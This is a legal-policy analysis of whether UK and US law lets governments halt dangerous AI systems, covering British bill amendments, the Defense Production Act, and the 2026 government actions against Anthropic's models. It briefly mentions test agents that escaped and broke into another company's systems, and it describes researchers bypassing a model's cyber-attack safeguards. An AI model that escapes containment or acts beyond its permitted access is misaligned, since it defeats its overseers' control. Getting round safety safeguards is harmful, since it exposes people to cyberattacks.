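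Parliament's role would have been weaker than under the Civil Contingencies Act. The Secretary of State would have had to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House, but neither House would have had to approve the order, and it would have had no expiry date. A data centre could have reopened only after it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. These terms would have spared ministers from renewing emergency regulations every thirty days, but would also have let them keep a business closed for months without a vote.

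The main check was the High Court. An operator whose systems officials had switched off could ask the court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or award compensation. Since the court could make "any order it thinks fit", a judge could probably have considered whether the shutdown was sensible as well as lawful, which goes further than ordinary judicial review. As drafted, this right applied when officials stepped in themselves, so an operator that obeyed an order to switch off its own machines would presumably have had to rely on judicial review. The clause did not settle whether the machines would stay off while the court decided.

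MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June along with dozens of other amendments. Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the British government to regulate them. The clause was not added to the Bill. The government could easily outvote its critics that day. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected an amendment on Britain's dependence on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. At the Bill's second reading in the Lords, on 14 July, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in the Bill.

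### The government's refusal

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that his amendment would have allowed the government to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, and that he called the power a "vital safety net". UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that he also wanted to give the AI Security Institute inspection and enforcement powers. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so they mostly use amendments at that stage to get an answer from the government.

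The government rejected the idea of a shutdown power. It argued that blocking access to a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. A week earlier, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government's objection applies to restricting access as well as to shutting a system down, though ministers may have seen a difference between the two.

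The objection is right about some dangers. If a model can help a terrorist design a weapon, the terrorist can use it from any country where it runs. Halting a British training run would also achieve little if a foreign company finished an equally dangerous model a month later. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Many of the training runs that might worry a British minister will therefore take place abroad.

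The objection is weak in scenario B. If a model in a British data centre is disrupting hospitals, the hospitals need that model to stop, even if similar models are running in Virginia. Anyone restarting it abroad would need the weights, the computing power and a reason to carry on. If the disruption were an accident, as when OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face, the developer would have no such reason.

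The government had also just proposed powers that make sense only if action within Britain is useful. In August it tabled amendments that would let ministers order British companies to remove a foreign supplier's products from critical systems, even though the supplier could keep selling them everywhere else. Such an order is meant to reduce Britain's own exposure, and a British shutdown order could serve the same purpose.

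Halting an AI system in its developer's home country can have effects far beyond that country. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded ministers in the June debate that the American government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to an Anthropic model. Britain hosts fewer of the important AI companies and machines, so a British halt order would probably have less effect, but this has no bearing on whether the order would be lawful.

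Ministers also defended the Bill's narrow scope. In a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister who introduced it in the Lords said that the government regulates "only where we must". In January, a minister had told the Commons that the essential services covered would be those whose failure "poses imminent threat to life". On this view, a cyber security law should protect particular services and leave the regulation of particular technologies to other laws. That is a reasonable way to organise legislation, but it is a poor reply to new clause 12, because the clause applied only to data centres and only when an AI system had compromised a computer network, and the Bill already covered both subjects.

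Neither the futility objection nor the argument about scope includes a claim that ministers already have the power to halt an AI system. In the opening speech in the Lords, the minister came closer to saying that they lack it. The minister said that in some cases "even secondary legislation is too slow", and that the government had no emergency power "within the NIS regulations", the 2018 rules that the Bill updates. The minister did not mention the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which a minister can make secondary legislation within hours. The omission is some evidence that the government did not see the Act as its answer to an AI emergency, since this was an obvious time to mention it. The evidence is weak, though, because a minister asking for new powers has little reason to draw attention to existing ones.

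### Directions under Part 4 of the Bill

A minister who rejects a kill switch can also argue that other powers would be enough. The best candidate in the Bill is Part 4, which would let the Secretary of State give binding directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk. The minister in the Lords called these directions "essential last-resort levers", almost the same phrase as in Sobel's clause, and gave the example of ordering an organisation to remove an intruder from its network.

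Part 4 would reach several of the companies that can physically stop an AI system. Large data centres would be regulated companies, and cloud providers already are under the 2018 rules. AI developers might not be covered. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet could perhaps count as a cloud provider, and a regulator could designate a developer as a "critical supplier" to an essential service, but a developer with no such customers would probably fall outside Part 4.

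In scenario B, Part 4 would work well. The Secretary of State could direct the cloud provider or data centre to cut the model off, on the grounds that it is compromising the networks the Bill is meant to protect. The penalties are also much heavier than those in emergency regulations. The Bill as introduced set the maximum fine for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cloud provider with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion.

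Scenario A is more doubtful. Ministers could argue that a dangerous training run in a regulated data centre is a risk to national security. The data centre's lawyers would reply that nobody has attacked its network, that the customer is using the machines as agreed, and that Parliament gave ministers this power to deal with cyber security. A court might accept either argument.

The August amendments would add a different kind of direction. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the government adapted them from the law it used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in Britain's 5G networks, and extended them to energy, water, transport, health and data centres. Ministers could order a company in those sectors to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to disable or remove them, if using them created a risk to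 national security. The power would apply wherever the supplier is based.

An AI model is an obvious example of such a service. If a power company used a foreign model to balance the grid and the model started to misbehave, ministers could order the company to disconnect it without the foreign developer's cooperation. This deals well with one version of scenario C, in which a model hosted abroad disrupts British services. But the order binds only the model's user, so the model would keep running for everybody else. The order is also no help against an attack from outside, because a hospital, for example, can't remove a model that it never installed.

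These directions could also take time to arrange. Ministers could give them only to companies, or types of company, already named in regulations, which both Houses would normally have to approve first, although urgent cases would have a faster procedure. Ministers would also have to consult the company and the supplier if practicable, unless doing so would harm national security, and allow a "reasonable period" for each step the direction required. For a power company already named in the regulations, the remaining steps could still take less than a day.

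Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would have slowed part of the process by requiring at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers gave a Part 4 direction to a whole category of companies. Ministers could have shortened the period in an urgent case, and a national security direction to a single named company would have been exempt. The two proposals are compatible, but together they show how hard it is to write emergency powers that allow quick action in a real crisis while requiring a slower process at other times.

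MPs had worried about secrecy from the start. In committee on 10 February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had censored for security reasons, and the minister replied "Yes". Spencer raised the exchange again two weeks later (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The August amendments would let ministers forbid the recipient of a direction to reveal that it exists, and would not require them to send the supplier a copy. An AI developer can hardly challenge a direction in court without knowing about it, so secrecy would make a direction more likely to stay in force, even though it would not affect whether the direction was lawful.

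### The October clause

On 12 October the government announced a suite of measures (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), and a week later it tabled its own AI amendment to the Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refuse.

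Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government may ask for wide powers for a modest purpose. The Bill appears to reach foreign companies through its category of critical supplier. Smith argues that if a British energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer, even if the product is built on open weights.

Neither account suggests that ministers could use the clause to halt a model. The clause deals with information, where British law is weakest, because ministers cannot demand the test results they may need before making emergency regulations. A power to inspect and test would largely solve that problem for any developer it covered. In June an MP had proposed a more modest amendment, under which data on incidents involving machine learning would go to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

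The clause would cover scenario A only if the developer became a critical supplier through its earlier products, because a model in training supplies nothing to anybody. Whether inspectors could then demand test results for the unfinished model would depend on detailed rules, which the government has promised to write after consulting the industry.

The clause would be difficult to enforce against a company in California with no British staff or assets. But the government could combine it with the August powers. If a developer refused to let officials test its model, ministers might decide that the untested model was a security risk and order British power companies and hospitals to stop using it. The developer would lose customers, although the government would have to show that the ban was a necessary response to a real risk and not just a punishment for refusing. There would be disadvantages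 for Britain too. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving little time for scrutiny. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords would examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. The Bill was therefore not yet law on 5 December 2026, and ministers could not have used any part of it in an AI emergency that day.

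The Bill's duty to report incidents is less controversial but may matter more in a crisis. Regulated companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet disrupted any service. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks, would receive every report and might notice that several victims were describing the same attacker. That would help in scenario B, where officials may not know which model is responsible, but it would not help much if only the developer could recognise its model, because the duty to report falls on the victims and their suppliers.

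### Older laws on energy, communications and investment

Several narrower laws were already in force. Each gives ministers power over a particular industry, and none mentions AI.

| Law | Who must obey | When ministers can use it | What it could do to an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Act 1976 | Anyone who produces, supplies or uses fuel or electricity | An actual or threatened emergency affects energy supplies | Ban data centres from using electricity |
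| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Electricity companies | To protect electrical installations, or to limit the effects of an emergency that may disrupt supplies | Have a data centre disconnected |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Communications providers, through the regulator Ofcom | Ministers reasonably believe it is necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Cut the links between a data centre and the outside world |
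| Investigatory Powers Act 2016, section 252 | Telecommunications operators in Britain | Ministers consider it necessary for national security and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner approves | Possibly order a company to switch off a service |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | The parties to a deal | Someone gains control of a company or asset, which creates a security risk | Block the deal or attach conditions to it |

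The energy powers are the bluntest. Britain used a similar law during the three-day week of 1974, when most businesses could use electricity on only three days a week. An order against data centres would stop training runs and finished models alike, and it would bind both the company using the electricity and its supplier. However, both Acts require a threat to energy supplies. A model attacking the power grid would easily meet that test, but one disrupting payments would not. Neither would a training run that merely might produce something dangerous. A minister who used a fuel shortage law against such a run would be using it for a purpose Parliament never intended, and the courts regularly strike down decisions for that reason.

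The National Security and Investment Act covers software, know-how and equipment as well as companies, and a licence can count as a deal. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Disobeying an order can lead to five years in prison or a fine of 5% of worldwide turnover. But a developer that trains a model on its own machines does not acquire the model from anyone, so there is no deal to block. If the developer had recently bought the chips, or signed a contract to rent them, ministers might call that deal in for review and impose an interim order while they investigated. They would have to show that the risk came from the deal, which would be harder the longer the developer had been using the machines.

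Section 132 of the Communications Act is more promising. It can be used to protect public safety as well as national security, and the danger need not come from the communications network itself. Ministers could tell Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's right to serve a particular data centre. In scenario B this might end the disruption within hours, because a model with no outside connections cannot reach a hospital. The machines would keep running, so the order would not end a training run, but it would make it harder for the model or its weights to leave the building. In scenario C, ministers might order British networks to stop carrying traffic to a foreign model. However, it is debatable whether a power to restrict a provider's services extends to blocking one website, and users could often get round the block.

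The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 may contain the most useful power, but also the least certain. Section 252 allows ministers to require a telecommunications operator to take any steps the ministers consider necessary for national security, and it mentions dealing with an emergency as defined in the Civil Contingencies Act. The 2016 Act defines operators broadly enough to include many companies that store or manage messages, so a firm that offers a chatbot or rents out servers could plausibly be one. If the firm refused, ministers could ask a court for an injunction. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve each notice, which would cause some delay but make the notice easier to defend afterwards.

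A company would object that Parliament passed the 2016 Act to govern surveillance and that shutting down its main product is not the kind of "step" Parliament had in mind. The objection would be stronger for a training run, which involves no communication with the public, than for a chatbot that is already causing harm. Neither side could cite past practice, because the notices are secret and outsiders do not know whether a minister has ever used one to make a company switch something off.

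## The US Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The US Defense Production Act is broader than any of Britain's powers over industry, and the American government routinely uses parts of it. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A halt order makes a company stop doing something, but Congress wrote the Act to make companies produce things.

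### The three remaining titles

Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles lapse in the early 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain.

Title I, "priorities and allocations", contains the Act's powers to compel. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4511, the President can make any capable company accept an order that serves the national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. Officials call this a rated order. The President can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defence.

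Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Title VII contains definitions, a power to demand information, and a provision that lets competing companies make voluntary agreements without breaking antitrust law. AI developers could perhaps use such an agreement to pause training together, but none of them would have to join.

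Title I is easy to invoke. The President only has to consider the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy production, homeland security, space, preparation for disasters and, since 2003, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. In 2022 President Biden used the Act during a shortage of infant formula. His memorandum, reproduced beside the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, let the health secretary control the distribution of ingredients in the civilian market.

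If baby milk counts as national defence, so does stopping a model that is disabling hospitals. A dangerous training run could probably count as homeland security. The President would not have to show that anything was about to happen, which is the hardest part of the British test in scenario A. A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency before the powers could be used. This would be only a small obstacle, since the President can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

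### Six days left

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the powers lapse during October and November 2025. A law then revived them, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill later extended them to 30 September, according to the report's 2026 update.

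The powers did not lapse in September because Congress extended them again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap budget law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 5 December, most of the Act was therefore due to expire in six days. A House committee had voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 2031, but by August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

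Congress will quite likely renew the Act again, since it nearly always has, but the short extensions still matter for a halt order. An official who ordered a month's pause on 5 December would be relying on a power that might expire the following week. Prosecutors could still charge a company for having disobeyed the order before the expiry date, under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* and the section that follows it, but this would not keep the order in force. The information power would outlast the rest, because its text gives the President two more years to use it.

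### Can a power to allocate stop anything?

The President can allocate chips and data-centre capacity, but it is unclear whether denying both to a training run and leaving the machines idle would count as allocation.

The government could reasonably argue that cutting off a customer's supply counts as allocation, because allocating a scarce resource includes deciding who gets none of it. The Commerce Department's allocation rules allow for a "directive", which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities. An order to a cloud provider to stop supplying one customer's training run would fit that description well.

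The government also has a wartime precedent for using an allocation power to shut down a lawful business. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered America's non-essential gold mines to close. It acted under a law that, in almost the same words as the Defense Production Act, let the President allocate materials and facilities. The mine owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The government therefore has some reason to think it would not have to pay for a similar shutdown.

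However, the gold mine closures also support the opposing argument, because the Board wanted to move scarce workers and machinery to copper and other war metals. An official who halts a training run because the model is dangerous has no other use in mind for the chips and would be content to leave them idle.

The Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act allow allocation only when rated orders cannot meet defence needs, or could do so only by severely disrupting the normal economy. They also require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not to make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order aimed at a single developer would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Commerce can change the rules, but it has to follow them until it does.

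The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* (2014) sets a stricter condition for such control. The Commerce Secretary must find in writing that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the country's defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The finding goes through two White House advisers to the President, who must approve it.

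Advanced chips might meet the first part of the condition. The second part depends on the government needing the chips for defence, which it does not in scenario A. Government lawyers would do better to argue that the condition doesn't apply. It mentions only "a material", while rented computing power is a service and a data centre is a facility. It also covers only general distribution, and an order about one customer is not general. Both arguments seem right on the wording, but officials would still face the basic question of what "allocate" means.

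No modern case settles whether the Defense Production Act's allocation power could be used to halt an AI system. Rozenshtein's Lawfare analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), cites work by James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, showing that governments have hardly used the power since the Korean War. They rationed aluminium and copper during that war and redirected medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in each case someone else needed the goods.

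Two neighbouring provisions of the Act are of little use for halting an AI system. The Act forbids hoarding materials that the President has designated as scarce, but a developer running its chips day and night is not hoarding them. Congress designated energy as a strategic and critical material in 1980, but it added that this gives the President no new power to compel the allocation of electricity, so the designation would be a poor basis for cutting off a data centre's power.

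### Crowding out a training run

Officials could avoid the argument about allocation by using rated orders. Suppose a training run occupies 100,000 rented chips, and the Pentagon places a rated order with the cloud provider for all of them to run its own simulations. The provider must serve the Pentagon first, so the developer's run stops for lack of chips. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, this would cost the government $6 million a day, or $180 million a month, which is expensive but affordable in a real emergency.

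The order would need to meet a real defence need. If emails showed that officials had no use for the chips and had invented the simulations, a judge could find that the stated reason was a pretext. Most large developers also have some machines of their own. Under the Commerce rules, a company can normally refuse a rated order for a service it does not perform, so a developer that has never rented out its data centre could refuse on that ground. Commerce can direct the developer to accept the order anyway, but would then rely on a less certain power. The developer would also keep its saved progress and could look for another 100,000 chips elsewhere.

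The Act is therefore a makeshift tool for scenario A, the dangerous run in a domestic data centre. It would work best if the government had a real use for the machines. An order only to end the run and leave the chips idle might well survive for a few days while a court considered it, but relying on it after that would be risky.

Scenario B is easier to fit within the Act because a model that is disrupting payments or hospital systems is damaging critical infrastructure, and the definition of national defence includes the "protection and restoration" of such infrastructure. Officials could direct the cloud provider to stop supplying the model, and could place rated orders for the engineers, equipment and computing power needed to restore services. The rated orders would move scarce resources to a more urgent use. Cutting off the model would still be the weakest part legally, but a judge would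 be considering it as part of an effort to restore hospital services.

The process can be quick. The Commerce rules let officials give a company as little as six hours to accept or reject a rated order if a disaster has already happened, and twelve hours if one is imminent. A written finding for the President could presumably take a day if the White House treated it as urgent.

### Why a company might obey

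The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Congress set the fine in 1950, when it was worth well over $100,000 in today's money, and has never raised it. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but an executive would take the prison term seriously, and its maximum is four times the British one.

A court order would be a better tool than the fine. The government can ask a federal court for one against anyone who has broken the Act or is about to, and under the Act the court "shall" grant it if the government shows this. Disobeying the court order would be contempt. However, the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that judges kept their usual discretion under almost identical words in a wartime price-control law. A judge would also have to decide whether the halt order was lawful before granting the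 court order.

A cloud provider has another reason to cooperate, because the Act protects companies from liability for what they do to obey an order under it, even if a court later declares the order invalid. A provider that cut off a customer's training run at the government's informal request could face an enormous claim for breach of contract. With an order under the Act, it could cut the customer off and leave the government to defend the order. This protection is one of the few permanent parts of the Act. It may be the Act's most useful provision in an AI emergency, since a provider that is willing to act but worried about being sued can end a run in minutes.

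### The information power and the 2023 order

The information power fills much of the gap that was most serious in Britain. The President can demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. If someone does not comply with a subpoena, a court can order them to do so and hold them in contempt if they ignore the order. These powers do not require an emergency, but officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no government agency already has adequate data.

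President Biden used this power in an executive order of October 2023. It required companies training models above a very high computing threshold to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

Writers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order exceeded the Act. The Act's wording gives that view some support. The President can demand only information needed for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, which includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The number of chips a company has is plainly relevant to such studies, but whether its model will explain how to culture a virus is a question about public safety, and Biden was not planning to buy the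 model or allocate anything.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argues for using and updating the Act, but it shares Mercatus's view that the Act fits AI safety poorly. Mercatus treats the poor fit as a reason not to use the Act, while CSET treats it as a reason to fix it. Neither position depends on the present text being clear.

The objection would be weaker in scenario A than it was in 2023, because officials deciding whether to issue a Title I order about a particular training run would need the test results to administer the Act. But this assumes that Title I could apply to the run, and a developer that wanted to keep its results secret would start by denying that it does.

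### Hegseth's deadline

On Tuesday 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that barred it from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January Hegseth had told officials in a strategy memorandum to put a standard "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract within 180 days.

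Hegseth did not say what an order would require, so Rozenshtein considers the possible demands. The mildest is that Anthropic supply the government with the ordinary version of Claude ahead of other customers. That would be a normal rated order, and nobody disputed that it would be lawful. But it would have been useless to Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the conditions on its use.

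A demand for the same model without the contractual limits is harder to classify. The government would say that the product is unchanged, since the weights and abilities are the same, and that it only wants different terms of sale. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a different product, which it doesn't sell to anyone. This matters because it is doubtful whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and did not.

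The Commerce rules partly support Anthropic. A company can refuse to provide a service it does not perform, or to sell to a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override either refusal, and the allocation power explicitly mentions "conditions". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government.

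Removing safeguards from the model itself would be a much bigger demand. Besides the limits in its contract, Claude is trained to refuse certain requests, so Anthropic would have to retrain it. A retrained model looks like a new product, but the government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and it may be right. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act does authorise compulsion, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position.

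Retraining would also raise a free speech question. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, forcing Anthropic to remove the model's limits would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions made by algorithms are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

A halt order would avoid some of these problems because it would not require the company to make a new product or express anything. A developer might still claim that forbidding it to train a model is like forbidding a newspaper to print, though that claim seems weaker when the order concerns what the model can do rather than its opinions. The Act fits a halt order less well, however, because it is meant for obtaining things, and Hegseth at least wanted to obtain something from Anthropic. Every reading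 of the Act that would have helped him depends on the government being a customer, which it would not be if it ordered a halt.

Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court. The threat only had to be credible enough to make Anthropic give in, and even an uncertain statute can support such a threat. A similar threat could work for a halt, since a developer might pause a run for two weeks to avoid a court fight over the meaning of "allocate". But Anthropic didn't give in, and officials facing a dangerous model could not count on the next company to give in.

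### How courts treat old laws put to new uses

Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize the executive to decide matters of vast economic or political importance, and the executive loses if the statute is ambiguous. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The President had relied on a 1977 law that allows him to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the Court held that regulating did not include taxing. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

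A developer would rely heavily on that case, arguing that if a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, a power to allocate may not include a power to forbid. The government could answer that Congress clearly authorised economic compulsion in the Defense Production Act, and that some judges are reluctant to apply the doctrine to national security.

The Act is more likely to support a narrow order in an emergency than a general policy of slowing AI down, because a broad order is more clearly a question of vast national importance. Forbidding anyone in the United States to train a model above a certain size obviously raises such a question. It is less clear that pausing one company's training run for a month does, although the pause would be a serious matter for the company.

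The steel seizure case shows what happens if the Defense Production Act does not authorise the government's action. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on the President's general constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful, even in a wartime emergency, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

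The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, included a seizure power at the time. The government told the Court that the procedure for using it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Black, who wrote the Court's opinion, was not persuaded. Congress let the seizure power lapse in 1953, so a President who wanted to seize a data centre today would have a weaker legal case than Truman had. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Jackson reasoned that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. A court could easily treat Congress's choice to let the seizure power lapse as such a decision.

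*Youngstown* is more encouraging about speed. A district judge ruled against the seizure three weeks after it began, but the appeals court suspended that ruling a day later, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court held Truman's order unlawful, 55 days after the seizure began. A halt order that lasted 55 days would cover a good part of many training runs.

### The designation that replaced the threat

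Hegseth did not carry out the threat. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two measures were hard to reconcile, since the threat assumed that the military could not do without Claude and the designation treated Claude as too risky to use.

A designation is much weaker than a halt order. It pushes a company out of defence work, but Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. The litigation is nevertheless the best recent evidence of what happens when an American AI developer challenges a national security order.

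The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its actions in two courts. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and concluded that the balance favoured the government.

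The final rulings split the same way. In August the California court held that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

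Seven months passed between Hegseth's threat and the appeals court's decision. A training run of two or three months would have finished long before that decision if it had been allowed to continue, so the interim rulings, which took weeks, would have determined whether it was halted. Rozenshtein expected a company that received an order under the Defense Production Act to obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. In an emergency, that compliance is all the government needs, unless the judge grants the restraining order.

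The April ruling suggests that some judges would side with the government at that stage, and its case would be stronger if officials had test results showing that the model was dangerous. The August ruling indicates that a government that halts the model of a company it has been quarrelling with in public will have to show that it acted because of the danger and not the quarrel. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls rather than the Defense Production Act.

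## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to the company's newest model. Congress had never passed a law for halting AI models, so the episode is evidence against the claim that existing law is too slow to stop an AI system.

The Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Officials can use this law without declaring an emergency, so the episode shows that ordinary trade law can take a model offline within hours, but not that a general emergency statute can. The order also depended on a foreign connection, which may be missing in a case involving a dangerous model.

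### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

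On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours pressing Anthropic to withdraw it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, from an Anthropic source, that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still online, and the binding letter came several hours after the call.

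The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone and left its older models running. Officials had tried persuasion and phone calls without success, then succeeded within five hours of issuing a legal order. This is good evidence that Anthropic complied because of the order's legal authority and not just because of pressure.

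The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the models had been offline for almost nineteen days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

### The argument over the evidence

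Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the supposed bypass amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

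Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account, acknowledging that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, though every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Sacks had described the danger very differently, as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

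On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass. It was defending its own product, but it named the models it had compared, so outsiders could repeat the tests, and the government published no evidence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

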